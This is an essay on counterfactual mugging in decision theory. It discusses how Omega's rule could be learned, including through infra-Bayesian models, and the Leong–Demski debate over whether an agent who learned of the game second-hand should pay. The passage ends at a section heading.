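Anyone who watches a game of Newcomb's problem to the end sees both what the player chose and what the closed box held. In counterfactual mugging, an onlooker sees whether the person pays the $100 when the coin lands tails, or whether the person receives the $10,000 when it lands heads. Omega's rule connects these two facts, but the coin lands only one way for each person, so the onlooker never sees both for the same person.

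### Two thousand people, one toss each

Suppose Omega visits 2,000 people once each. Half would pay if asked and half would refuse, and the coin lands heads for half of each group.

| | The 500 who get tails | The 500 who get heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who would pay | Lose $100 each | Receive $10,000 each | $4,950 |
| 1,000 who would refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An onlooker can't draw up this table, though it would be strong evidence about Omega's rule. People who get heads never have to decide about the $100, so the onlooker doesn't know which row they belong in. The onlooker sees only that 500 of the 1,000 people who got tails paid, and that 500 of the 1,000 who got heads received $10,000.

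At least three rules predict those figures:

- The mugging rule: Omega pays those who would have paid.
- The random rule: Omega pays a random half.
- The reverse rule: Omega pays those who would have refused.

Watching another million people in the same proportions would leave the onlooker's relative odds for the three rules at their prior values, because all three rules make the same predictions about those people too.

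Those odds decide which policy looks better before the toss. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 more than refusing under the mugging rule, $50 less under the random rule and $5,050 less under the reverse rule. If the mugging rule has probability m, the reverse rule has probability v and the random rule has the rest, paying is worth 5,000(m − v) − 50 dollars more than refusing. So paying is better only if the mugging rule is more likely than the reverse rule by more than one percentage point. Most people would find the reverse rule far-fetched, but they wouldn't have learned that by watching.

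An onlooker can learn more if groups of people differ in how often they pay. Suppose that in one town 90% of those asked pay and 90% of those on heads receive money, while in another town both figures are 10%. Under the random rule, 50% of people on heads would receive money in each town. Under the reverse rule, 10% would in the first town and 90% in the second. Both rules are therefore wrong. In the one remaining rival, Omega learns what share of a town would pay and then gives money to that share of the town at random. Your own policy would then make almost no difference to what you get.

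### Evidence about the other side of the coin

Someone who meets Omega several times will probably get both heads and tails. If a baker pays on tails one week and receives $10,000 on heads the next, the $10,000 was certain under the mugging rule, provided her habits are steady, but had a probability of one half under the random rule. If ten people each get heads once and tails once, and every result on heads fits the habit seen on tails, the evidence favours the mugging rule over the random rule by 1,024 to 1.

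This doesn't exclude more ordinary explanations, such as Omega rewarding people who have paid it before. An onlooker could test that by considering only people who got heads first, but the $10,000 may have made them more willing to pay $100 later.

A contract signed before the toss avoids both problems, because the onlooker then knows, before Omega pays anyone, what each person would do on tails. Suppose ten people have promised to pay on tails, with a heavy penalty for breaking the promise. If all ten get heads and each receives $10,000, the odds are again 1,024 to 1 against the random rule. People who volunteer to sign may be unusual in other ways that Omega rewards, so it would be better to choose the signers by lottery, as clinical trials assign treatments at random.

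Even then, the evidence concerns people with contracts. It fits the rule "Omega pays anyone who has signed" as well as it fits the mugging rule, but under the first rule someone who would have paid without a contract gets nothing. The difference matters because Leong was asking about a person who had not precommitted.

The test is easier with computer programs, because anyone can run two copies of a deterministic program and give them the same inputs except for the result of the coin. If the copy that gets tails pays and the copy that gets heads receives $10,000, an observer sees both sides of the rule applied to what is in effect one agent. Omega would have to pay the heads copy before the tails copy answers, since otherwise it could wait for the answer instead of predicting it. Identical twins are a poor substitute because they may well respond differently to a stranger's request.

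An onlooker who can read a program's source code needs only one copy of the program. If that copy got heads, the onlooker could work out what it would have done on tails, although this may take as much computing as Omega's own prediction. Omega's source code would be even more useful because it would contain the rule, but the onlooker would need some assurance that Omega runs it.

Onlookers can also ask people what they would do, and the answers can be useful even though some people misjudge themselves or lie. Suppose an interviewer asks everyone before the toss, and 80% of those who would pay and 80% of those who would refuse answer accurately. Under the mugging rule, 80% of the people who said they would pay should receive money on heads, compared with 50% under the random rule. If the coin lands heads for 20 people who said they would pay, and Omega gives money to 16 of them, the evidence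 favours the mugging rule by about 47 to 1.

Leong had suggested learning from reports of other people's muggings. If those reports covered only the coin, the payments and the replies, a listener would be in the same position as the onlooker at the start. The reports would also have to include something about what people whose coin landed heads would have done if it had landed tails, or about how Omega decides.

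If Omega visits you, you may know whether you would have paid, which an onlooker doesn't know. If you get heads and are certain that you would have paid, receiving $10,000 doubles the odds of the mugging rule over the random rule. If your only meeting with Omega comes up tails, you learn nothing about how Omega treats people who get heads, because it asks everyone who gets tails for $100.

### Kosoy's doubt about learning the rule

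Kosoy raised a more general difficulty in August 2019, four months before Leong's discussion with Demski. Commenting on Finnveden's post, she wrote that it was unclear how any agent could learn from observation that Omega's response depends on a counterfactual world. She thought her own method for learning with incomplete models could handle repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, but it didn't work here because no model of the kind it used could express this dependence.

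A model in reinforcement learning usually gives the probability of the next observation, given the agent's actions and observations so far. When the coin lands heads, the agent has not answered any request in that round, so the model has no answer to condition the payment on. A simple learner that tracked the average payoff after each reply on tails would go wrong in a different way. It would find that paying brings −$100 and refusing brings $0, and would settle on refusing. In repeated Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the same kind of learner gets the money right after it takes one box.

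Kosoy's remedy was to let the agent precommit, which would make the assumption about Omega testable. The agent would sign a contract before the toss and receive $10,000 half the time. A simple learner could then discover that signing is worth $4,950 on average and not signing is worth nothing.

Demski doubted that this was satisfactory, because an agent might make foolish commitments before it had learned enough about the world, and harm itself permanently. Kosoy replied that commitments would have to expire after a finite time, and that the agent might be able to choose the limit itself. Demski still saw a trade-off in such schemes. An agent that thinks only briefly before fixing each policy may seem more fully updateless, but it takes longer to learn to choose well.

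Kosoy also wasn't convinced that counterfactual mugging is a fair test, meaning a problem that any sophisticated agent should be able to solve. She suggested that an agent that suspected its world contained such muggings might want to build a successor that could precommit, even if the agent itself couldn't.

Precommitment adds a choice before the coin toss, which makes the rule learnable. It can help an agent that expects Omega to visit again, and onlookers can learn from agents that precommit. But someone who first hears of Omega after the coin has landed tails has no earlier choice to learn from.

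### Models that leave some things open

An incomplete model predicts some things and leaves others open. Kosoy used another puzzle, XOR blackmail, to explain how an agent can learn with such models. A blackmailer can predict what you will do and knows whether your house has termites. He writes to ask for $1,000 only if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or you will pay. Suppose termites infest 1% of houses and cost $1 million. Once you receive the letter, paying is evidence that you don't have termites, though it does nothing to prevent them.

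One incomplete model of the repeated problem puts the chance of termites at 1% whatever you do and doesn't predict whether a letter will come. Under this model, if you always refuse, you lose at most $10,000 a round on average. Another model predicts only that there will be no termites if you pay the blackmailer. It fits everything you will see, but because you can't count on receiving a letter, it guarantees only that you will lose at most $1 million. An agent that compares these guarantees will refuse to pay.

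Kosoy and Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, developed this approach into a framework called infra-Bayesianism and presented it in August 2020, beginning with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. In its simplest form, each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a policy by its worst expected result over the set. This is like the maximin rule for choice under ignorance, but the agent assumes the worst only about what the hypothesis leaves open. The agent still has a prior over hypotheses and can learn which of them fit.

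Kosoy explained the application to predictors in March 2021 on the podcast AXRP. A hypothesis can leave open what Omega has predicted. If the agent then does something Omega did not predict, the hypothesis assigns the result infinite utility. Omega is by assumption a perfect predictor, so the agent will never see such a result. Because the agent prepares for the worst, it ignores infinitely good outcomes and acts as if Omega will be right. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which represents a contradiction.

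They also had to change how the agent updates. If it discarded the heads branch after seeing tails, it would abandon the policy it had preferred before the toss. Kosoy used counterfactual mugging as her example of this failure. In the more general form of the theory, the agent tracks how likely its present branch was at the start and the utility it expected in branches that did not occur.

### The loss from paying and from refusing

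Brittany Gelb set out the mathematics for several problems of this kind in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), a sequence of posts that Kosoy and Appel now recommend over their own as an introduction. She posted the part on predictors on 3 December 2025. LessWrong's index of posts on infra-Bayesianism listed no later treatment of these problems as of 26 May 2026.

Her model of the repeated mugging works as follows.

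1. Each state records the policy that Omega has predicted and what the agent has observed so far in the round.
2. At the start of a round, the model leaves open which policy Omega has predicted.
3. As long as the agent acts as predicted, events follow the probabilities given in the problem.
4. If the agent acts otherwise, the model treats this as a contradiction and gives it no weight, so it adds nothing to the agent's expected loss.
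5. When the round ends, the next prediction is open again.

Gelb measures results as losses between 0 and 1. Receiving $10,000 is a loss of 0 and paying $100 is a loss of 1. Ending with $0 is a loss of 1 − 100/10,100, or about 0.99, because it is only slightly better than losing $100. The expected losses for one round are then:

| | Omega has predicted paying | Omega has predicted refusing | Worst case |
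|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's policy is to pay | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| The agent's policy is to refuse | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the agent pays and Omega has predicted this, it loses $100 on tails (a loss of 1) and receives $10,000 on heads (a loss of 0), so its expected loss is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. If Omega has wrongly predicted refusal, the agent gets nothing on heads, which contributes ½ × 0.99 to the expected loss. On tails it pays, which contradicts the prediction, so this case contributes nothing.

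If the agent refuses and Omega has predicted this, the agent gets $0 either way and its loss is 0.99. If Omega has wrongly predicted payment, the agent gets $10,000 on heads and tails leads to a contradiction, so the total loss is 0. Each policy's loss is greatest when Omega is right, and paying has the smaller loss in that case, so the agent pays.

The cautious agent pays only because its model gives contradictions no weight, which rules out the possibility that Omega has misjudged it. If paying after a wrong prediction counted as an ordinary loss of $100, the payer's worst case would be ½ × 0.99 + ½ × 1 = 0.995, while the refuser's would still be 0.99, so the agent would refuse.

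### When a prediction is never tested

The method can fail if Omega acts on a prediction that is never tested. Such problems violate a condition that Kosoy and Appel called pseudocausality. A problem satisfies it if every inferior policy differs from the best one in at least one situation that has a nonzero probability under the inferior policy. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, an agent must not be punished for what it would do in situations that have no chance of occurring.

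Counterfactual mugging satisfies the condition because the coin has a one-half chance of landing tails whatever your policy is, so if you would refuse to pay, there is a real chance that you will have to refuse. The mugging would fail the condition if Omega used a coin with two heads, because Omega's payment would then depend on what you would do in a situation that could never arise.

Gelb's example of failure is a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Omega puts $1 million in the second box only if it predicts that you would take only that box if you saw it full. Someone who would take both therefore finds the second box empty and leaves with $1,000. They never see a full box, so they never do anything that conflicts with the best policy.

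Now suppose you would take only the full box, but Omega has wrongly predicted that you would take both. Omega leaves the box empty, and you take the $1,000. Nothing you do contradicts the prediction, so this case remains possible under the model. Your worst case is $1,000, a loss of 0.999 on the scale Gelb uses here, whether you would take only the full box or both. An agent with this model will expect to find an empty box and has no reason to prefer either policy. In the actual problem, the better policy, taking only the full box, brings $1 million.

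Some noise can fix this if the agent plays many times. Suppose Omega fills the box by mistake 1% of the time even when it expects you to take both. These mistakes may reveal a wrong prediction about you. In the model, the weight of a prediction that stays wrong falls to about 37% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. But in a single round, the two policies still have the same worst case, so the fix doesn't work in a one-shot problem. Kosoy had also considered having the agent occasionally act at random, which works in a similar way, but she found it somewhat hacky.

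Gelb's theorem covers repeated problems that satisfy pseudocausality. As the agent comes to care almost as much about later rounds as about earlier ones, the smallest achievable loss in the model approaches the smallest achievable loss in the actual problem. Policies that approach the optimum in the model also approach the optimum in the actual problem.

The proof relies on harmful wrong predictions losing their weight over time. If the agent follows the best policy, a prediction that would leave it with more than the smallest possible loss also has some chance of producing a contradiction in each round, so the weight of a long run of such predictions shrinks towards zero. In the mugging, a wrong prediction about a payer has an even chance of producing a contradiction in each round, so less than 0.1% of its weight remains after ten rounds.

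### Expressing the rule and learning it

Gelb's model answers part of Kosoy's 2019 worry. Kosoy had said that the space of models did not include Omega's dependence on a counterfactual world, but a model whose states record the predicted policy can express that dependence. This is progress because an agent can't learn a rule it can't represent.

It doesn't explain how evidence would lead an agent to adopt this model. The theorem compares the best policy in the model with the best policy in the problem, and Gelb's conclusions about learning apply to agents that already have the right model among their hypotheses. Kosoy stated this condition on AXRP, where she promised convergence "assuming that the relevant hypothesis is in our infra-prior".

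An agent that does start with the model can test it against some alternatives by meeting Omega repeatedly. Suppose the agent also considers the random rule. It pays every time Omega asks, and the coin lands heads in ten of twenty rounds. If it receives $10,000 all ten times, the odds are 1,024 to 1 against the random rule. The results could also fit a simpler rule, that Omega rewards whoever paid the last time it asked. But an agent that cares enough about later rounds should pay under that rule too, so it may do well without knowing which of the two is true.

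This is direct exposure, in which the agent's own steady habits provide evidence that an onlooker lacks. An agent that meets Omega only once can't collect that evidence. The losses of 0.5 and 0.99 still apply to a single round, so an infra-Bayesian agent that gave the model enough weight from the start would still adopt a policy of paying. That policy would come from its prior, or from whoever designed it, unless the agent had some other source of evidence about Omega.

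### Whether to believe Omega

Omega is one possible source, since it can state in a sentence the rule that an onlooker can't see. But it explains the rule while asking for $100, and a swindler who had never tossed a coin could give the same explanation. Someone who has done well by believing other speakers has some reason to trust strangers, but less reason to trust one who profits from being believed.

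Suppose any visitor who claims to be Omega is either genuine or an impostor. A genuine Omega tosses its coin and follows the mugging rule. An impostor always asks for $100 and never pays. Let g be the probability, before any toss or request, that the visitor is genuine.

With a policy of paying, you can expect to gain $4,950 from a genuine Omega and to lose $100 to an impostor. With a policy of refusing, you get $0 from either. Paying is therefore better, as judged before the toss, if

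4,950g − 100(1 − g) > 0,

which simplifies to 5,050g > 100. So g must be above 100/5,050, or about 2%.

The table shows the break-even point for someone who pays whenever a visitor asks. Out of 10,100 visits, 200 are genuine.

| Kind of visit | Number | Total gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, heads | 100 | +$1,000,000 |
| Genuine, tails | 100 | −$10,000 |
| Impostor | 9,900 | −$990,000 |
| All visits | 10,100 | $0 |

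Visitors ask for money on 10,000 of these occasions, and only 100 of those visitors are genuine. So once a visitor has asked you for $100, the probability that you are dealing with a genuine Omega has fallen from about 2% to 1%. In general it falls from g to

(g/2) / (g/2 + 1 − g) = g/(2 − g),

because a genuine Omega asks only half the time and an impostor always asks. A request for money is therefore evidence that the visitor is an impostor. If you started at 10%, you should now be at about 5.3%.

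The thresholds of 2% and 1% apply to the same policy, assessed at two moments. For someone who considers only what will happen after the request, paying loses $100 even if the visitor is certainly genuine, so no amount of trust in Omega makes paying better.

At the break-even point there are 49.5 visits from impostors for every genuine one. The probability g may also depend on the policy itself. If people in your town are known to pay, swindlers will have a reason to go there, and a policy that was profitable when few people knew about it may start to lose money.

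A visitor who tosses a coin and sometimes hands out money may still mislead you about the details. Demski wanted the agent to be confident about three of these details, and the calculation is much more sensitive to one than to the other two. The table gives the break-even point for each, assuming that everything else Omega says is true and that it predicts payers and refusers equally well.

| Claim in doubt | Before the toss, paying is better if |
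|---|---|
| The coin is fair | Heads has a probability above 0.99% |
| Omega pays those it expects to pay | It keeps this promise more than 1% of the time |
| Omega predicts what people would do | It is right more than 50.5% of the time |

Paying can be worthwhile even if you have a lot of doubt about the coin or the promise, because $10,000 is so much more than $100. Doubt about the predictions matters more, because a poor predictor often pays people who would have refused. If the predictor is right only half the time, your policy doesn't affect your chance of getting the $10,000, and paying just costs you $100 on tails.

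Omega could demonstrate its skill by predicting other choices of yours, and you could check those predictions yourself. But a swindler might also be good at predicting people, so Omega's skill wouldn't show that it pays anyone. If you saw records of people receiving $10,000, you still wouldn't know how Omega had selected them.

A large prize is also a reason for suspicion. In the version Kosoy described on AXRP, the prize is $1 million, so the threshold for g falls to about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. But an impostor can promise $1 million as easily as $10,000. If a larger prize makes you more willing to pay but no more doubtful about the visitor, you will be easy to exploit.

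### A witness with nothing to gain

A disinterested witness may be more useful. Suppose you think there is a 0.1% chance that a visitor is genuine. Before the toss, a friend who has answered all nine of nine yes-or-no questions correctly tells you that the visitor is genuine. If you began with no idea how reliable she was, her answer multiplies your odds by ten and raises the probability to about 1%, which is still below the threshold. If a second friend with the same record agreed, and her mistakes were independent of the first friend's, the probability would rise to about 9%.

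If these friends only watched Omega visit people once each, they couldn't tell the mugging rule from the random or reverse rule, however honest and careful they are and even though they gave nine correct answers about other matters. They would be more reliable if they had compared people with and without contracts, run two copies of a program, or read Omega's source code. You could then learn the rule from them without having met Omega yourself.

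## Counterfactual mugging: whether someone who learned of it second-hand should pay

Suppose witnesses with good evidence have told you Omega's rule, and you believe them. You have never met Omega or signed any agreement with it. Omega now appears, shows you that its coin has landed tails and asks for $100. You know all about the game, but you may still doubt that this knowledge gives you a reason to pay.

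### The case for refusing

Nesov's original 2009 post removed most of the ordinary reasons for paying, so the only effect of paying is that you have $100 less. Omega is completely honest. You will never meet it again, so you have no reputation to protect. You first hear of the game after the toss, when it is too late to sign a contract. Readers who believe in the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics might see a reason to pay in another self who collects the prize, so Nesov asked them to assume that the coin lands tails in nearly every branch of the universe.

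Leong favoured paying, but he set out at length the case for refusing. He compared the mugging with Newcomb's problem, where someone who acts as if they had committed themselves to one box finds that box full. In the mugging, if the coin lands tails, someone who acts as if they had made no commitment keeps their $100. The refuser can admit that they would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but they think this is irrelevant because it landed tails.

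A refuser may also not care what happens to the person they would have been on heads, and Leong saw nothing inconsistent in this. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) shows that someone can care about what would have happened, as well as what did, and still satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. So it is coherent to care about the lost $10,000, but the axioms don't require it, and the refuser can be coherent too.

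One of Nesov's readers gave an example meant to make paying seem natural. A lottery van comes to your house while you are out, with two tickets left at $100 each, one of which wins $10,000. Your neighbour Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Most people would feel that they owe Bob $100. But that feeling is much weaker without certain features of the example. Bob is a friend, you would like him to do the same again, and he might have given you a winning ticket without asking whether you would have paid for a losing one.

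Two quick arguments for paying avoid the main dispute. The first appeals to doubt about who is right. Let c be the probability you give to the view that you should judge by the calculation made before the toss. If a dollar counts the same on both views, paying is better when 4,950c is greater than 100(1 − c), which is true when c is above about 2%. Leong thought this argument was fine for someone who really meets Omega, but it doesn't explain why the view might be right.

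The other reason to pay, which Demski mentioned, is that you may be a simulation. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by simulating you seeing tails, in enough detail that the simulation can't tell it is one. Omega needs the simulation only when the real coin lands heads, so you should assign a probability of 1/2 to being the simulation. If you are, paying earns the real person $10,000. This reason holds even after you see tails, but only if Omega predicts this way and the simulation cares about the real person.

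### Thinking ahead

Demski's main argument starts from the fact that people discussing the mugging are thinking ahead rather than facing Omega. He holds that decision theory is thinking we do ahead of time to help us make decisions later. From a reader's position, heads and tails are equally likely, so a policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Demski counts it against a way of deciding if someone using it would sign a contract to pay but refuse to pay without one.

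He compared this with a trip to a grocery store. You may plan to go and then change your mind when you learn that the store is closed. But it would be a mistake to plan to go even if the store is closed, and then go home when you learn that it is. If your preferences stay the same, what you think you should do in a given situation shouldn't change just because you find yourself in it.

The comparison leaves out what makes the mugging hard. Your plan for a closed store affects only what happens if the store is closed, so the best plan is also the best act when the time comes. But your plan for tails also affects what you get on heads, so the best plan can differ from the best act even though your preferences have not changed.

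Demski describes a card game in which the same thing happens without a perfect predictor. Alice gets a High or a Low card with equal probability and may show it to Bob, who then states the probability p that it is High. Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every Low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob knows that a hidden card is High, so she loses $1 on each High card. Her average loss is 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 each time and she always loses 25 cents. Showing a Low card would save her 25 cents on that card, but a policy of showing Low cards raises her average loss from 25 cents to 50.

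Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein make a general argument for choosing policies in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). If agents are scored before they observe anything, one that chooses among policies does at least as well as an updateful agent, because it can always pick the policy the updateful agent would follow. The updateful agent can't always copy it in return. Once the coin has landed tails, though, the updateful agent has $100 more because it refuses to pay.

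Leong agreed that people should commit to paying in future muggings, but asked about one already in progress. He asked Demski to imagine that Omega wants to cut off your hand, and would have saved your life if the coin had landed the other way. Most people would find it very tempting to keep the hand. Demski thought one could still see losing it as a good deal, just as people risk harm for those who would do the same for them. Leong answered that this would not persuade an agent that is selfish toward its counterfactual selves.

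### When you heard about it

Someone who learns the rule from others may be better placed than the person in Nesov's story, because they may learn it before their own coin is tossed. If your witnesses told you about Omega a month ago, before the toss, you were then in the same position as Demski's reader, and even an updateful agent would have had a reason to decide to pay. Omega could have foreseen that decision just as it can foresee the effect of a contract.

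If you had already decided to pay, you now only have to carry out that decision. If you heard about Omega last month and gave it no thought, you missed an opportunity by your own standards. But an updateful agent needn't accept that as a reason to lose $100 today.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, another forum post from 2009, asks where the payer's probability of 0.5 comes from. If you hear of the problem before you know how the coin landed, you can use 0.5 for each side. But if you learn Omega's rule and the result at the same moment, you never knew the rule while giving heads a probability of 0.5. You can imagine a time when you did, but you have to explain why imagining it should affect what you do. Leong wanted a justification for someone in this position.

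### How many refusals are too many

Demski's milder claim was that an agent may refuse finitely many muggings while it learns. Suppose an agent refuses the first k muggings and pays in the rest. Before each toss, refusing has an expected cost of $4,950, so the agent's average expected loss over n muggings is 4,950k/n dollars. This falls towards zero as n grows, while an agent that always refuses loses an average of $4,950 per mugging. But as Leong pointed out, this standard would allow anyone whom Omega mugs only once to refuse.

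Demski attributed the difference to perspective. From outside, a few refusals look like mistakes that an agent makes before it learns. He thought Leong was taking the perspective of an agent that has not learned better yet. But you have already learned the rule from your witnesses, so you can't excuse a refusal by saying you are still learning how Omega behaves. You could still say you are learning how to reason about such a rule, as Demski thought many agents must.

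His later essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (August 2024), on updateless decision theory, describes a case in which paying forever may be a mistake. Omega asks you for $100 because a coin landed tails, and you pay. The next week it asks again, based on the same toss, and says it will come every week forever. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000 in every week in which you would have paid on tails.

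An updateless agent should keep paying, because the odds and the sums are the same each week. By the hundredth week, it has paid $10,000 over a coin flip that it has long known came up tails. Demski expected many readers to feel foolish by then. One commenter replied that the case is like a mugging in which Omega appears only once but asks for a regular payment, so the repetition only raises the stakes.

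Demski considered a rule he called Eventual Learning, under which the agent acts updatelessly, but from a starting point that moves forward in time. For example, it might always act on what it knew a year ago. If Omega keeps asking for money over the same coin toss, the agent pays for a year, $5,200 in total, then accepts that the coin landed tails and stops. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because a year ago it didn't know how this week's coin would land. Demski wanted to show that updatelessness can prevent learning, and didn't claim that the rule is correct.

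This also helps explain "not for ever". An agent that refuses on every new coin keeps giving up good bets, but one that eventually stops paying on a single old coin gives up only one very large bet.

### Each side's charge of circularity

Leong objected that it is circular to defend paying on the grounds that payers do better on average. This defence is meant to show that you should take into account outcomes you know did not happen, but the average already includes one of them, the $10,000 that payers would have received on heads. Someone who leaves it out finds that paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing.

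Demski answered that the objection is circular too. Leong left out heads because you know that the coin landed tails, but updateful and updateless theories disagree about whether knowing this is enough reason to leave heads out. If you judge theories by the method you already use, you will always endorse that method. A causal decision theorist will conclude that you should reason causally, and an evidential one that you should reason evidentially.

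Leong conceded that he had no argument from first principles for considering only what actually happened, but he treated it as the default because an average person would start there. He wanted an argument strong enough to change that person's mind. Demski thought that the average person would also start with ideas about duty, honour and consistency, which can have some of the same effects as updatelessness.

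Demski denied that his argument was circular, saying that it relies on a fact about what decision theory is for. If you start as an updateful agent and ask how you should act in future muggings, you will conclude that you should pay. He added that the problem needs both outcomes of the coin flip, because without heads, Omega would just be asking you for $100 for no reason.

Leong called the point about the purpose of decision theory an attempt at "proof-by-definition". He said one could just as well imagine a mugging that has already begun. He also thought the problem requires only that the coin might have landed heads, which doesn't show that heads should matter now.

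Both charges of circularity seem fair, but the positions are not quite symmetrical. Before the toss, an updateful agent should, by its own standard, stop being updateful about future muggings. This is a real criticism that doesn't assume heads matters after a toss. But the agent can meet it by resolving to pay in every mugging whose coin has not yet been tossed and to refuse in any mugging it learns about too late. Demski's argument gives such an agent no reason to pay on tails if it has only just heard of Omega.

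An updateless agent might also want to change. A decision theory "tiles" if an agent that uses it, and could rewrite itself, would keep it. In 2024, Demski knew of no theorem showing that updateless decision theory tiles, and a commenter on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* suspected that in general it doesn't. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for several versions of the theory. Such results can show that, under certain conditions, an agent that pays has no reason to start refusing, but they don't give someone who already refuses a reason to pay.

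Leong's objection also applies to a more recent comparison of theories, *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), which scores each theory by the expected utility of an agent that follows it. One theory, PDT, gets the highest possible score if the agent's relevant beliefs are correct and the theory affects the agent's utility only through the act it implies. Applying this to the mugging would require treating the whole policy as the act, because when the coin lands heads, Omega rewards people for an act they never perform. Someone who refuses to pay can also object that the score averages over both sides of the coin.

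The two sides may be answering different questions. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* proposes the name "commitment theory" for the kind of theory that Demski favours. On this view, you use it to choose which commitments to make, and you use its rivals to choose the best act once you are in the situation. This explains why Leong and Demski agreed so easily about future muggings. But someone facing Omega on tails still has to decide which question to act on when choosing whether to pay.

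### Which observations to set aside

Learning about Omega from witnesses is an observation, just as seeing the coin land is. The usual reason for paying requires you to rely on what the witnesses told you but set aside how the coin landed, so you need a principle for treating the two observations differently.

An updateless agent can use testimony to some extent. Its policy might be to pay if reliable people have described Omega and Omega then asks for money. But the agent judges that policy by the probabilities it had before anyone told it anything, and these may give weight to strange possibilities.

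In Demski's Lizard World example, your prior gives a probability of 1/2 to living on Earth and 1/2 to living among lizards, who greatly reward people whose policy is to be updateful, including in muggings on Earth. If you are fully updateless, you will refuse to pay Omega on Earth whenever the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950. Seeing that you live on Earth makes no difference, and neither does hearing it from any number of honest witnesses, because the reward goes to the self you would have been in Lizard World.

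An updateful agent would stop thinking about the lizards as soon as it knew where it was. So the readiness to learn from others that Leong relied on can conflict with the updatelessness that he and Demski both wanted. Demski concluded that realistic agents need some compromise between being updateful and updateless.

A natural compromise is to use everything you know about how the game works and to be updateless only about the coin. Demski said in 2019 that even an updateless agent will refuse if its prior already includes the result of the toss. He added that an agent's makers would have a reason to create it that way only if they already knew the result and did not want to be updateless about it. Under this compromise, you would take your prior from a moment when you knew the rule but not the result. That is easy if the witnesses told you about Omega a month ago. If you learned the rule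 and the result together, you have to construct the prior yourself, and someone who refuses to pay can ask why you chose that one.

### Whether it matters how you learned

Leong cared that the agent has the information the problem requires, and much less about how the agent got it. Demski asked why an agent that learned about the mugging indirectly should think about it differently from one that learned through repetition.

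One answer is that an agent who learns from repeated muggings has more to gain by paying than one who learns second-hand. If you expect ten muggings and pay whenever Omega asks, you end up worse off only if all ten coins land tails, a 1 in 1,024 chance, because one heads brings in more than enough to cover the other nine payments. Someone who sees tails in the only mugging they will face is certain to lose $100 by paying. Witnesses can teach them the rule and truthfully report that regular payers become rich, but that doesn't give them later rounds in which to win the money back.

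Suppose a woman has been through twenty muggings and knows that the next is her last. She has told her brother everything she learned, and he faces his first and only mugging. Both coins land tails. Neither of them will get anything in return for paying, so it is hard to see why she has a reason to pay that he lacks, though she may be more inclined to pay because paying has worked well for her. This supports Leong, at least if she could put everything she learned into words.

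To defend his position fully, Leong would have to show that a report can contain everything relevant that experience teaches, including any skill in thinking about Omega. He would also have to say what reason the report gives the brother to pay on tails, because the sister's experience of winning money is no longer a reason even for her. Demski would have to show that generalising from repeated cases is right even if no further rounds will follow, not just that learners do it. A habit that worked for twenty rounds might be a mistake in the last one, as it was in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor expects players to repeat their previous choice.

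### The Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma

Leong wanted a justification for paying that did not depend on averaging over outcomes that never happened. In December 2019, he and another forum member independently came up with what he called the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma. Omega tosses a coin, tells you the result and, whichever way it lands, asks you for $100. It then gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

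| Your policy | You get on heads | You get on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |
| Refuse on both | $0 | $0 |

An updateless agent pays whether the coin lands heads or tails, and gets $9,900 for certain. An agent that sees the coin, considers only possibilities consistent with the result, and treats its reply on the other side as fixed will refuse either way and get $0. The first agent does better however the coin lands, so the comparison doesn't require averaging over the two results, and Leong's own charge of circularity doesn't apply.

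The name fits because each reply looks like a move in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Here the other player is the person you would have been if the coin had landed the other way. If it lands heads, refusing leaves you $100 better off than paying, regardless of what you would have done on tails. The same is true if it lands tails, regardless of what you would have done on heads.

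Someone who waits to see the coin and then decides to refuse would refuse on either side, so Omega gives them nothing. A critic might say that they would refuse on the side they see but would have paid on the other, which is worth $10,000. Someone could follow that policy, but they would get the $10,000 only if the coin landed on the side where the policy is to refuse.

A more serious objection, from one reader, is that the same way of thinking produces your replies on heads and on tails, so paying now is strong evidence that you would have paid if the coin had landed the other way. You can therefore pay in order to get $10,000 yourself, without caring about counterfactual selves or evaluating policies, much as an evidential chooser takes one box in Newcomb's problem. On tails in the original mugging, paying can't get you the $10,000, so you can consistently pay in the new problem and refuse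 in the old one.

Leong agreed that paying in the Counterfactual Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't commit anyone to paying in the mugging. He still thought the dilemma refuted the principle that you need to consider only possibilities consistent with what you know. But he had assumed that an agent's replies on heads and tails were independent, and he later accepted that an agent who knows how it decides may reasonably think they are linked. He suggested raising the price on tails to $200, so that an agent could sensibly pay on one side and refuse on the other. An agent who paid on both would then net $9,900 on heads and $9,800 on tails.

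The change weakens the link, but the critic still has a good response. If the two replies are linked, paying brings you money in the ordinary way. If they are fully independent, paying on heads does nothing to get you the prize on heads, and only a judgement about whole policies favours paying. That judgement is more attractive here than in the mugging, where the policy of paying is better only on average. Here the gain of $9,900 is certain, so a person who follows the policy ends up better off than one who always refuses, however the coin lands.

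Leong's case builds on Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness*, which describes the same contrast. In "all-upside" problems, the agent that decides updatelessly gets the benefit itself. In "mixed-upside" problems, such as the mugging, the benefit goes to other possible selves, and its size depends entirely on the agent's prior. Demski thought the two types might need different methods.

### A mugging on a digit of pi

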